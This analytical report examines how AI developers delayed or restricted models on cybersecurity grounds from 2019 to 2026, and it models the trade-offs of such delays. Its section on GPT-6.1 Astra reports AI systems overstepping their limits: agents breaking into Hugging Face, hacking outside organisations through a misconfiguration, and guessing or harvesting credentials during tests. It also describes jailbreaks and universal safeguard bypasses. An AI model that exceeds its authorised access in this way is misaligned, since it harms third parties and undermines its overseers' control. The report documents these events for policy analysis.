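Among the named sceptics, Marcus has come closest to changing his position. In April he collected doubts about Mythos Preview, and in October he said his prediction of a "perfect storm in cybersecurity" had come true. The two views are compatible, since Anthropic could have oversold one model while attacks using other models increased. He now argues that regulation must cover more than the most advanced models.

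Lawson (2026) argues in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* that Marcus's evidence lumps AI hacking together with ordinary attacks, deepfakes and disinformation. Marcus suggested that agents might have helped attack refrigerators in French supermarkets, but experts told Politico that the hackers most likely used traditional methods. Lawson's objection weakens Marcus's claim but doesn't refute it, because the claim also rests on the ARTEX cases, which don't depend on the refrigerator attack.

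The White House shifted its attention more clearly than any of the individuals did. VandeHei and Allen write that it focused on safety rules and data centres until about October, and that by late November its staff were assessing near-daily reports of possible breaches.

### Common ground

Both camps accept that models find real flaws and that people cannot repair them fast enough. Meyers and Stamos centred their warnings on this, and the unnamed researcher in the Reuters analysis used it to argue that the debate was about the wrong problem. No one quoted here expects the strongest abilities to stay with a few companies. Stamos feared Chinese open-weight models, Adam expected the technical barriers to fall, and Marcus wants rules for models below the frontier.

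They also recommend much the same defences. Matt Hartman, a former official at the American cybersecurity agency CISA, told Johnson that companies could monitor their agents, restrict what they may do and detect unusual behaviour. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complains that "doomers" use cybersecurity as an excuse, but he takes the summer's incidents seriously and wants businesses to harden their systems. The National Academies report recommends better software, stronger everyday security, faster response and more sharing of information about threats. These measures would also help against human intruders, so an organisation can adopt them without first deciding who is right about AI.

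Independent checks also have wide support. Newport would discount almost everything AI companies claim until outsiders can verify it. The specialists who spoke to Johnson criticised the lack of truly independent review, and the practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues agreed that the US government lacks its own dedicated capacity to test AI systems.

People who otherwise disagree accept that hurried repairs can cause harm. TrendAI warns that a single faulty update could cause a massive outage. *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank unconnected with Kramer's company, attributes some of November's disruption to a rapid series of patches for flaws that AI had found. A month earlier, AI tools had found a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, and many sites, including government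 ones, went offline while their owners fixed it.

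## Models delayed or restricted on security grounds, 2019 to 2026

An AI developer can hold a model back to give organisations some of the time they need to patch old software, improve their monitoring and train their staff. Since 2019, developers have published a weaker version first, given a model only to chosen customers, blocked its hacking abilities for most users, or put off training the next one. In one case a government order led a company to withdraw a model that was already on sale. News reports call nearly all of these measures a "delay" or a "pause", although they differ in what they withhold and from whom.

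### GPT-2 and gradual release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues the text it is given, but published only a small version and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing among the possible misuses; hacking had little to do with the decision to withhold the model. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of AI companies' warnings, points out that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the research team that built the model.

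OpenAI set no fixed condition for releasing the rest of GPT-2. It published larger versions in May and August 2019 while it and outside researchers looked for signs of misuse and for ways to detect machine-written text. Also in August, two Brown University graduates published their own replica of the full model and put the computing cost at about $50,000. OpenAI released the full model in November, almost nine months after announcing it, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

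People who distrust today's warnings often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. OpenAI did have a reason for caution, since it could not take back the model's parameters once it published them. That reason matters less now that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly sell access to models running on computers they control. If they release such a model too early, they can switch it off, but they can't undo what people have already done with it.

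### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to selected organisations. When it announced the model on April 7, 2026, many partners had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Most of the eleven supply software or equipment that many others depend on, so a repair by one partner can also protect customers outside the project.

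The partners were to search their own and open-source programs for flaws, test compiled software without its source code, and stage attacks on their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes. Since the thousand-run search of OpenBSD had cost less than $20,000, the credits could pay for roughly 5,000 searches of that size.

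Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to groups that support open-source maintainers. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. In hindsight the donations look too small relative to the credits, which were worth 25 times as much, because maintainers soon had far more reports than they could handle. Partners could also use the credits to write patches, but a volunteer still has to review each patch before accepting it.

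Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to release other models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test the safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. This condition did not depend on how many of the reported flaws defenders had fixed. If the safeguards had been ready in a week, Anthropic could have released a comparable model to the public while nearly all of those flaws were still open.

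The restriction failed in a small way almost immediately. According to Tech Trenches, unauthorised users reached the model on the day of the announcement, reportedly through an outside vendor. Anthropic later revoked their access. A developer can cut off anyone using a borrowed login, but not someone who has copied the model's parameters.

On June 2, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, bringing the total from roughly 50 to roughly 200. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before receiving access. Every additional partner brings more employees and contractors whose logins could leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation had a 1% chance of leaking access. The chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200.

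The new group added companies in power, water, health care, communications and hardware, sectors poorly represented in the first group. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, of which the expanded Project Glasswing reached at most about 0.2%.

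Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply for access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program instead of waiting for an invitation. The program now has three tiers, and members of Project Glasswing move to the one called Specialized Access. All three tiers include Anthropic's most capable models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with classifiers that block less than they do for the public. Much of the restriction therefore now comes from the classifiers, and how much they block depends on the applicant's tier.

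Later that month Amodei defended Anthropic's record and cited the delay as one of its sacrifices. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said the company had held Mythos back for four months and had turned away firms controlled from China. Tech Trenches dates the delay from February to June and quotes him as saying Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

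Nearly half of those four months had passed before the public knew that the model existed. Any new model needs some weeks of testing before launch, so the delay that Anthropic chose for security reasons may have been shorter than four months. The period ends in June, presumably with the release of Claude Fable 5.

### Claude Fable 5, withdrawn after its release

On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it could not yet offer abilities like those of Mythos Preview to everyone, because this would need "highly robust safeguards" that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. Its safety report on Fable 5 and a companion model, Mythos 5, is dated June 9. Either the safeguards were almost finished on June 2, or Anthropic settled for weaker ones than it had described. Its later defence of Fable 5 lends some support to the second explanation, because the company accepted from the outset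 that people would sometimes get past the safeguards.

On June 12, three days after the safety report, the government directed Anthropic under export control rules to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic switched the models off for all customers. The suspension lasted about 18 days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

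The government's letter to Anthropic cited national security but gave no specific concern, so the best account of the reason comes from the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The officials had described it to Anthropic only verbally. As far as the company could tell, it essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it.

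Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. The company found that other public models could identify the same vulnerabilities without any such technique, and it named GPT-5.5 as one with comparable ability.

Programmers make that request every day, and an attacker can word it the same way. A classifier that blocks it makes the model nearly useless for maintenance, but allowing it will sometimes help an attacker. Many users had already told Anthropic that Fable 5's safeguards blocked too much.

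If Anthropic's description is complete, the jailbreak was a poor reason to withdraw a model that the company says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But Anthropic could examine only the report it believed to be behind the directive, and officials may have known more than they told the company. The directive was also poorly suited to the danger, because it was aimed at foreign nationals and a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it. If Anthropic had been able to keep the model running for Americans alone, American criminals could still have used the jailbreak.

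In its defence, Anthropic distinguished between narrow jailbreaks, which extract some help in specific circumstances, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range of abilities. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. This suggests that one is hard to find, but far more people can try after a launch. Anthropic thought somebody would probably succeed eventually. It tried to make universal jailbreaks take a great deal of work to develop, and kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and shut down any that worked.

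Anthropic also warned that the government's standard, applied to every company, would essentially stop all new releases of advanced models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process for doing so. A draft bill it was promoting in October suggests the kind of process it wanted. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A jailbreak that reveals a few minor, known flaws would fall far below that threshold.

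### GPT-6 Astra, released without its strongest cyber functions

When OpenAI had a comparable model ready in August, it restricted particular functions instead of the whole model. The company rates dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first treated a model as High, the level below Critical, in February 2026.

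On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and on September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it called Astra its first model at that level. The rating seems inconsistent with Irregular's finding that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI may define "well protected" more loosely than Irregular does, or it may have chosen the higher rating as a precaution.

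OpenAI began the release two days later with a limited set of organisations, and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. OpenAI intended to extend access to less restricted versions through the Daybreak programme.

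This approach restricts ordinary users much less. A biologist or a web designer could use Astra in September, but could not use Mythos Preview at all in April. But it also makes the public rely more on the filters, because anyone with a paid ChatGPT account can look for a jailbreak in Astra, whereas an outsider who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview first had to obtain a partner's login.

Before the launch, OpenAI also paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter controls, stopped part of its training for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run of one type of training on hold until August 28. These steps came after OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, so they concerned what the models might do on their own at least as much as what customers might ask of them.

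### GPT-6.1 Astra and the two meanings of "security grounds"

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout to September 28 and attributes it to concerns raised by OpenAI researchers. OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests.

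"Security grounds" covers two different concerns. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because people might misuse it, while OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model might take harmful actions that nobody had asked for. A single model can raise both concerns, and the result for an outside victim may be the same, but a developer has to address them differently.

Project Glasswing's approach of giving the model to trusted defenders first makes sense when the danger is misuse. A bank that wants its security team to search its payment software with a powerful agent would be an ideal customer, since it is honest, easy to vet and better protected afterwards. But vetting the bank achieves very little if the danger is that the agent goes beyond its task, and the bank would be running the agent right beside its payment system. To address this danger in a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, the developer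 would have to train it to respect limits, restrict what it can reach, and monitor what it does.

Keeping a model from the public prevents customers from misusing it, but doesn't stop the model from exceeding its instructions, which can happen as soon as its developer lets it use tools. KTVU lists several cases from 2026 that began in tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on July 30 that its systems had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse reached the internet through a misconfiguration during a test by Irregular and hacked another company. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, by guessing passwords in one case and by finding passwords and credentials in a public repository in the other two.

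Model theft is a form of misuse, but ordinary safeguards don't help against it, because someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can run it without the developer's classifiers. The security of a restricted release therefore depends on how well the company protects the weights, whichever customers it gives access to.

A company that warns its model would be useful to criminals also advertises the model's ability, whereas admitting that the model exceeds its instructions gives customers a good reason not to buy it. OpenAI gave the second kind of reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which makes its explanation easier to believe. The interruption was too short to stop the product line, and by December 1 AISI was publishing test results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

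### Anthropic's announcement of November 30, 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law for the most advanced AI models and describes steps that Anthropic has already taken on its own. The essay announces a six-week delay to the start of training, a pause in releases and a limit on employees' use of a model.

#### The delay to pre-training

Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its general abilities from a huge collection of data. Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, so that the model more reliably does what people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern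 about one, had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if progress by January did not satisfy the company.

Anthropic has described how it is using the pause. It now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, has dealt with more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems and is gradually replacing outside software components with its own, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were moving there from the teams that build the models.

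Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Amodei concedes that this will recover some of the lost time, though by no means all of it, so the next model may be delayed by less than six weeks.

#### The pause on general release

The release pause affects models that are further along. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had recently stopped releasing new frontier models to the public, which delayed some launches. The company had found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It will resume releases when the classifiers improve, but Amodei did not say how many weeks that would take.

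The quoted passage doesn't name the models. Scripps News reports that Anthropic had kept releasing models in the preceding months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Tech Trenches dates the latest of these, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, to November 9, so the pause must have begun after that date or didn't cover those updates. Outsiders can't tell which products customers would have received without the pause.

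#### The limit on internal use

Anthropic also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while the company continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls. Amodei does not say in this passage whether this was one of the models whose release he paused. He describes the limit in the past tense, so it may have ended before he published the essay.

Better monitoring and controls address both the risk of misuse by a dishonest employee and the risk of what a model might do unasked, so this part of the announcement is closest to OpenAI's reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The pause on release is about misuse. The pre-training delay addresses both risks, since weight security protects against theft and alignment concerns the model's own conduct.

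#### How the press merged them

Johnson quotes the passages on release and internal use correctly, but his summary conflates them with the pre-training delay by saying that Anthropic is pausing the release of its latest model and that the delay gives researchers six more weeks. Nolan's headline also refers to a release, although her article says that Anthropic pushed back training. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, avoids the confusion by referring only to training. The CNN report carried by Scripps News distinguishes the release pause from the training delay.

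Anthropic will begin pre-training its next model in January at the earliest, and the model must then go through further training and safety tests before it goes on sale. Describing the delay as a six-week hold on a finished model would wrongly lead readers to expect a release in January. The models waiting for better classifiers could come out before the next model or much later than it.

The essay describes another waiting period, which restricts research but does not delay a model's release. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei wants a law that sets a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. The purpose is to slow the use of AI to build its own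 successors.

#### What outsiders can confirm

Anthropic had disclosed the pre-training delay before November 30, in the share prospectus it filed on October 26. Tech Trenches found a statement there that the company had recently chosen to delay the pre-training of a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. The prospectus listed the delay as a risk for investors, alongside a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even this critic accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

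Nobody outside Anthropic has seen the original schedule. One reader of StanislavKrym's post, writing as Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one generation of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the dates would be accurate but the delay would have set Anthropic back little. Another reader, RogerDearnaley, pointed to the researchers Anthropic is moving to safety work. Those transfers are expensive and involve more than a hundred people who know whether they changed jobs, so they would be harder to fake than a scheduled date.

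Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture what it calls "employee-like access". With that access, they could probably establish when pre-training was due to start and when it did, if Anthropic let them check and publish the answer. Tech Trenches' claim that nobody outside Anthropic could audit the schedule may therefore be too strong.

Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of what the delay will cost. The shares rose by about 7% when the market opened on November 30 and were up 15.9% by the close, according to WPXI. But MSCI was adding them to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy them regardless of their view of the essay.

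Amodei would like the law to impose delays of this kind on every leading developer. He discusses two methods: limiting the computing power available for AI research, and blocking the training or release of models that reach certain abilities without matching safeguards. According to Johnson, he prefers the second. He suggests that a federal centre could decide when a pause is needed. His position is compatible with Anthropic's protest in June, which was about the unexplained directive and the lack of a proper procedure.

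### The cases compared

The periods in the table have different kinds of starting points. GPT-2's runs from its public announcement, while Amodei counts the Mythos delay from two months before the public had heard of the model. The pre-training delay runs from a planned date known only inside Anthropic.

| Case | What was held back | From whom | Stated reason | Condition for lifting it | Meanwhile |
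|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February to November 2019 | The larger versions | The public | Fake news, impersonation, spam | None fixed; OpenAI watched for misuse | Two graduates published a replica |
| Mythos Preview, February to June 2026 | The whole model | Everyone except selected defenders | Skill at finding and exploiting flaws | Safeguards good enough to release other models of its class | About 200 organisations invited; an unauthorised group got in |
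| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, about 18 days from June 12 | Both models, after release | Foreign nationals by order, all customers in practice | National security; a jailbreak, as Anthropic understood it | An end to the government's directive | Anthropic's other models stayed available |
| GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026 | The strongest cyber functions | Everyone except selected testers | Critical rating for cyber | Wider access through the Daybreak programme | OpenAI began releasing the rest |
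| GPT-6.1 Astra, from September 2026 | The whole model | The public | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | A better balance between capability and such behaviour | AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 to at least January 2027 | The start of pre-training | Nobody yet, as the model does not exist | Weight security and alignment | Progress that satisfies Anthropic | Smaller-scale research continued |
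| New Anthropic frontier models, announced November 30, 2026 | General release | The public | Misuse classifiers not good enough | Better classifiers, with no date | Earlier models stayed on sale |
| One Anthropic frontier model, announced November 30, 2026 | Full internal use | Anthropic's own staff | Testing and controls not finished | Stronger monitoring and controls | Limited internal use |

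## How to judge whether a delay is justified

Long before AI, security researchers faced a smaller version of this problem when deciding how long to keep a newly found software flaw secret. The usual answer is about 90 days. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) traces the reasoning to an economic model by Arora and colleagues, in which a coordinator sets the publication date and the software's maker decides when to patch. Publishing at once leaves users without a patch, but a maker with no deadline can put off writing one. The best deadline gives the maker enough time to write the patch without letting it delay the work.

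Such a deadline protects users only if attackers don't already know the flaw, the maker can patch it before someone else finds it, and users install the patch before attackers can use it to work out an exploit. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI agents make all three conditions harder to meet. They think the important timing decision now belongs to the company that releases the agent.

Delaying a model's release differs from delaying the disclosure of a software flaw. Once everyone has installed a patch, attackers can no longer use the details of the flaw, but no patch removes a model's ability to find new flaws. In 2020, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned against assuming that the conventions of software security suit AI research, because publication helps defenders only if an effective fix exists and they can distribute it.

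Whether a delay is justified depends on how much danger the model adds, how long a head start defenders get, whether they use it to fix vulnerabilities, what harm the delay causes, whether outsiders can check the company's reasons, and what will end the delay. If the model adds no danger, the head start lasts only a week, or nobody fixes anything, a restricted release protects nobody, even if the company's security concerns are sincere.

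### What attackers could not do already

The relevant danger is how much more attackers can do with the model than without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called this "marginal risk" in a 2024 study of open-weight models, and found that existing research on cyberattacks and other misuse was insufficient to measure it.

For Mythos Preview, the answer depends on whether an attacker wants to find flaws or write exploits. When testers pointed small and public models at the right code, the models recognised several of the best-known flaws Mythos Preview had found. An attacker who only wanted to find flaws therefore lost less by not having it than the launch suggested. Mythos Preview had a larger lead in writing exploits. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites ExploitBench scores from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which measure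 the share of attack goals a model achieves. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5, 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.4 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. It would thus have added about 17 points for an attacker who could get past GPT-5.5's misuse filters, and about 36 for one limited to a downloaded model.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that restricting one model misses most of the danger, because a second company's model got similar scores on AISI's tests within weeks and a good scaffold can make an open-weight model much more capable. One could object that building a good scaffold takes expertise that the typical attacker lacks. The paper's own scaffold found all nine flaws with some assistance, but only after months of design work. The paper answers that state-aligned groups and organised criminals have the expertise, and that scaffolds become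 a commodity once published.

Criminals were using ARTEX within a month or two of its release, which supports the point about publication. But a gang with a good scaffold would presumably do better with a stronger model inside it, so withholding a model may still help even though it is not enough by itself.

A single danger rating hides these differences between attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes that any release decision include an "actor-delay and marginal-empowerment audit". The audit would estimate how many attackers would be enabled only by an easy public release, and how much harm they could do. It would also cover the effects on honest users, including how often the provider's controls block defensive work and how long it takes to get an exception. A company could then no longer cite foreign intelligence services to justify a delay that mainly held up amateurs.

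### How long the head start lasts

The best measurements of the lag come from AISI. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

The shorter figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. The longer one comes from simulated networks, including The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI also made no special effort to get the best results from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

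Attackers who wait for an open-weight model also pay less. A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did worse on the simulated networks. When an open-weight model matches a closed one, its users may be able to afford many more attempts than the closed model's first customers could.

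None of these open-weight models had reached Mythos Preview's level, and AISI warns that its figures don't predict how soon one will repeat the jump of April 2026. A rough estimate can be made from Epoch AI's finding that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on tests that mostly involve writing exploits. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind that trend, they should match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its announcement, between March and June 2027. Epoch AI's margin of error widens this range to between November 2026 and December 2027.

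On June 2, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. That forecast includes closed models, so it doesn't predict when attackers could download one. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports a similar estimate from Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, who said in June that open-source models might be only five to seven months behind. Because Strait works for AISI, his estimate adds little to the institute's own measurements.

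In July, frontier US models still had a head start in exploit writing. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a new Chinese open-weight model, and published the results on July 23, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels of ExploitBench. Its safeguards blocked none of the offensive work, so only its lack of skill limited what an attacker could do with it.

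A closed rival model shortens defenders' head start less than an open-weight one would. GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several of AISI's tests by April 30, about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, but OpenAI can filter requests and ban accounts. The length of the head start also varies among defenders. The launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, so a water company invited in June had about three months less to use it before the head start ended.

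### Whether defenders use the time

Mosk offers the best evidence so far on what the launch partners did with their early access. The study compares flaws published in the software of 13 large American firms that had Mythos Preview with flaws published in the software of Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. They published about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws and took no longer than before to fix the flaws reported to them.

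Attackers don't seem to have benefited from the extra publications. Mosk found no change in the number of these firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure, which is reassuring because each publication shows attackers where to look. The share of flaws exploited in that period fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting level of 1.4%. But if a firm publishes twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share halves. The fall is therefore not evidence that defenders had removed the flaws that attackers were relying on.

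The study also can't show whether users installed the patches. Anthropic chose the participants, which are among the firms best able to fix their own products. By November, open-source maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

Some delays give defenders no head start. Landolt and colleagues model a race in which the defender must find each flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker needs only to find the flaw, or reconstruct it from the patch, and write an exploit. In any round in which the attacker uses an exploit, the damage is d × (1 − c), where c is the share of machines that have the patch and d is the damage if none do.

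In this model, the defender gains when it alone has the new AI system. If both sides have it, or neither does, the attacker keeps the advantage of having fewer steps to complete. The model's success rates come partly from a panel of language models, so the direction of the result is more reliable than any specific length of delay derived from it.

By this reasoning, Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training has to be judged by whether the company's weights are harder to steal in January than in November, and whether it has made progress on alignment. The delay can't be justified as a head start for defenders, because it gives them no better tools. The same applies to the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, which has to be judged by the repair to the model itself.

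### A worked example

Suppose a new model reveals 1,000 equally serious flaws. Defenders write and install patches for a certain number each month, and attackers get a comparable model after six months. If the restricted model leaks, the leak happens after three months. These numbers are invented. The table shows the average share of flaws still open when attackers gain the ability to find them.

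| Flaws fixed and installed per month | No leak | 20% chance of a leak | 40% chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 89% | 90% |
| 50 | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 100 | 40% | 46% | 52% |
| 150 | 10% | 19% | 28% |

For example, if 1,000 flaws are open at the start and 100 are repaired each month, 700 remain after three months and 400 after six. With a 20% chance of a leak at three months, the average number of flaws still open is 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 700, or 460.

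The speed of repair matters much more here than secrecy. A leak does the most damage when defenders work quickly, because they lose months in which they would have fixed many flaws. If they fix only 20 flaws a month, 88% of the flaws stay open even if nothing leaks. Over a fixed period, doubling the rate of repair closes as many flaws as doubling the delay, without making anyone wait longer for the model.

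A delay can reduce exposure by more than the table suggests, even if, as Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* objects, restricting a release "only buys time". Exposure can be measured in flaw-months, where one flaw-month is one flaw left open for one month while attackers can use it. At 100 repairs a month with no delay, attackers start with 1,000 flaws and all are repaired after ten months, giving 5,000 flaw-months. With a six-month delay, attackers start with 400 flaws and all are repaired after four more months, giving 800. The delay allows 60% of the flaws to be repaired before attackers can use them, and it cuts exposure by 84%. At 20 repairs a month, it cuts exposure by only about 23%.

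The order of repairs also matters. Just Security notes that attackers have historically exploited only 5% to 6% of discovered vulnerabilities. At 6%, attackers would exploit about 60 of the 1,000 flaws, and defenders who knew which ones could fix them in three months at 20 a month. Nobody can predict exactly which flaws attackers will exploit, and a model that makes exploits easier to write would probably raise the percentage. Still, a defender who starts with the flaws that outsiders can reach without a login should do much better than the table implies.

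Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy, argued in 2025 for treating such periods as "adaptation buffers". She argued that dangerous abilities will spread anyway, and that society should prepare between their first appearance and their general availability. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends hardening the software that the internet runs on, sending technical help to operators of critical infrastructure, and replacing their outdated systems. Six months may be enough to make a good start on the most widely used software, but not to replace a power grid's control systems.

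### What the delay costs and who pays

Delaying a release can also shrink the developer's lead over its competitors. According to WPXI, Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic lost the full six weeks, it would lose almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a week of delay now means losing more progress than it did then.

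Delaying a release also hurts customers with no interest in hacking, because they have to wait to use the model for other things. They lose less when a company blocks only the dangerous functions, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

The most serious complaint is that early access leaves out some defenders. Just Security cites schools, hospitals and utilities that can't afford good security or can't replace equipment for which no patches exist. They may move to cloud services run by the few large companies with early access, making those companies even more powerful. European governments complained that a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. Anthropic didn't entirely control who got access, though, since the Trump administration reportedly resisted a plan to admit 70 more organisations.

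Some of the benefit reaches outsiders, since a small clinic can install the patches that the favoured firms publish. Software makers without Mythos Preview also benefited in a less obvious way. Mosk found that they got more attention from independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the favoured firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in them, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

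It's also doubtful that a small organisation could do much with the model itself. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that a small defender can have access to a model in principle but be unable to use it in practice. The clinic didn't write its software and can't patch it. It lacks someone to install updates and watch the alerts, and access to Mythos Preview wouldn't change that. Small software makers have a better claim to access. Anthropic offers them Claude Security, which uses its public models to scan code and suggest patches.

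In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, proposed a more systematic approach called differential access. Developers would share the less dangerous cyber tools as widely as possible, check who uses the stronger ones, and reserve the most dangerous for a few trusted defenders. Anthropic's three-tier Cyber Verification Program is much the same. The checks need to be quick, because a defender who waits two months for approval loses a third of a six-month head start.

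Excluding too many defenders can leave everyone worse off. In the earlier example of 1,000 flaws, if the firms with restricted access fix 20 a month and everyone together would fix 100 a month with general access, an immediate general release exposes the public to 5,000 flaw-months, as before. With six months of restriction followed by general access, the exposure after the restriction ends is 3,872 flaw-months.

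Restriction is clearly better if attackers can do nothing in the meantime. If their existing tools already let them use a fifth of the open flaws, they get another 1,128 flaw-months during the restriction, and the two policies are equally good. If they can use more than a fifth, the restriction does harm, because it slows defenders more than it slows attackers. A company that restricts a model for longer than a few weeks should therefore keep checking what attackers can do with the models they already have.

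### Sincere warnings that make money

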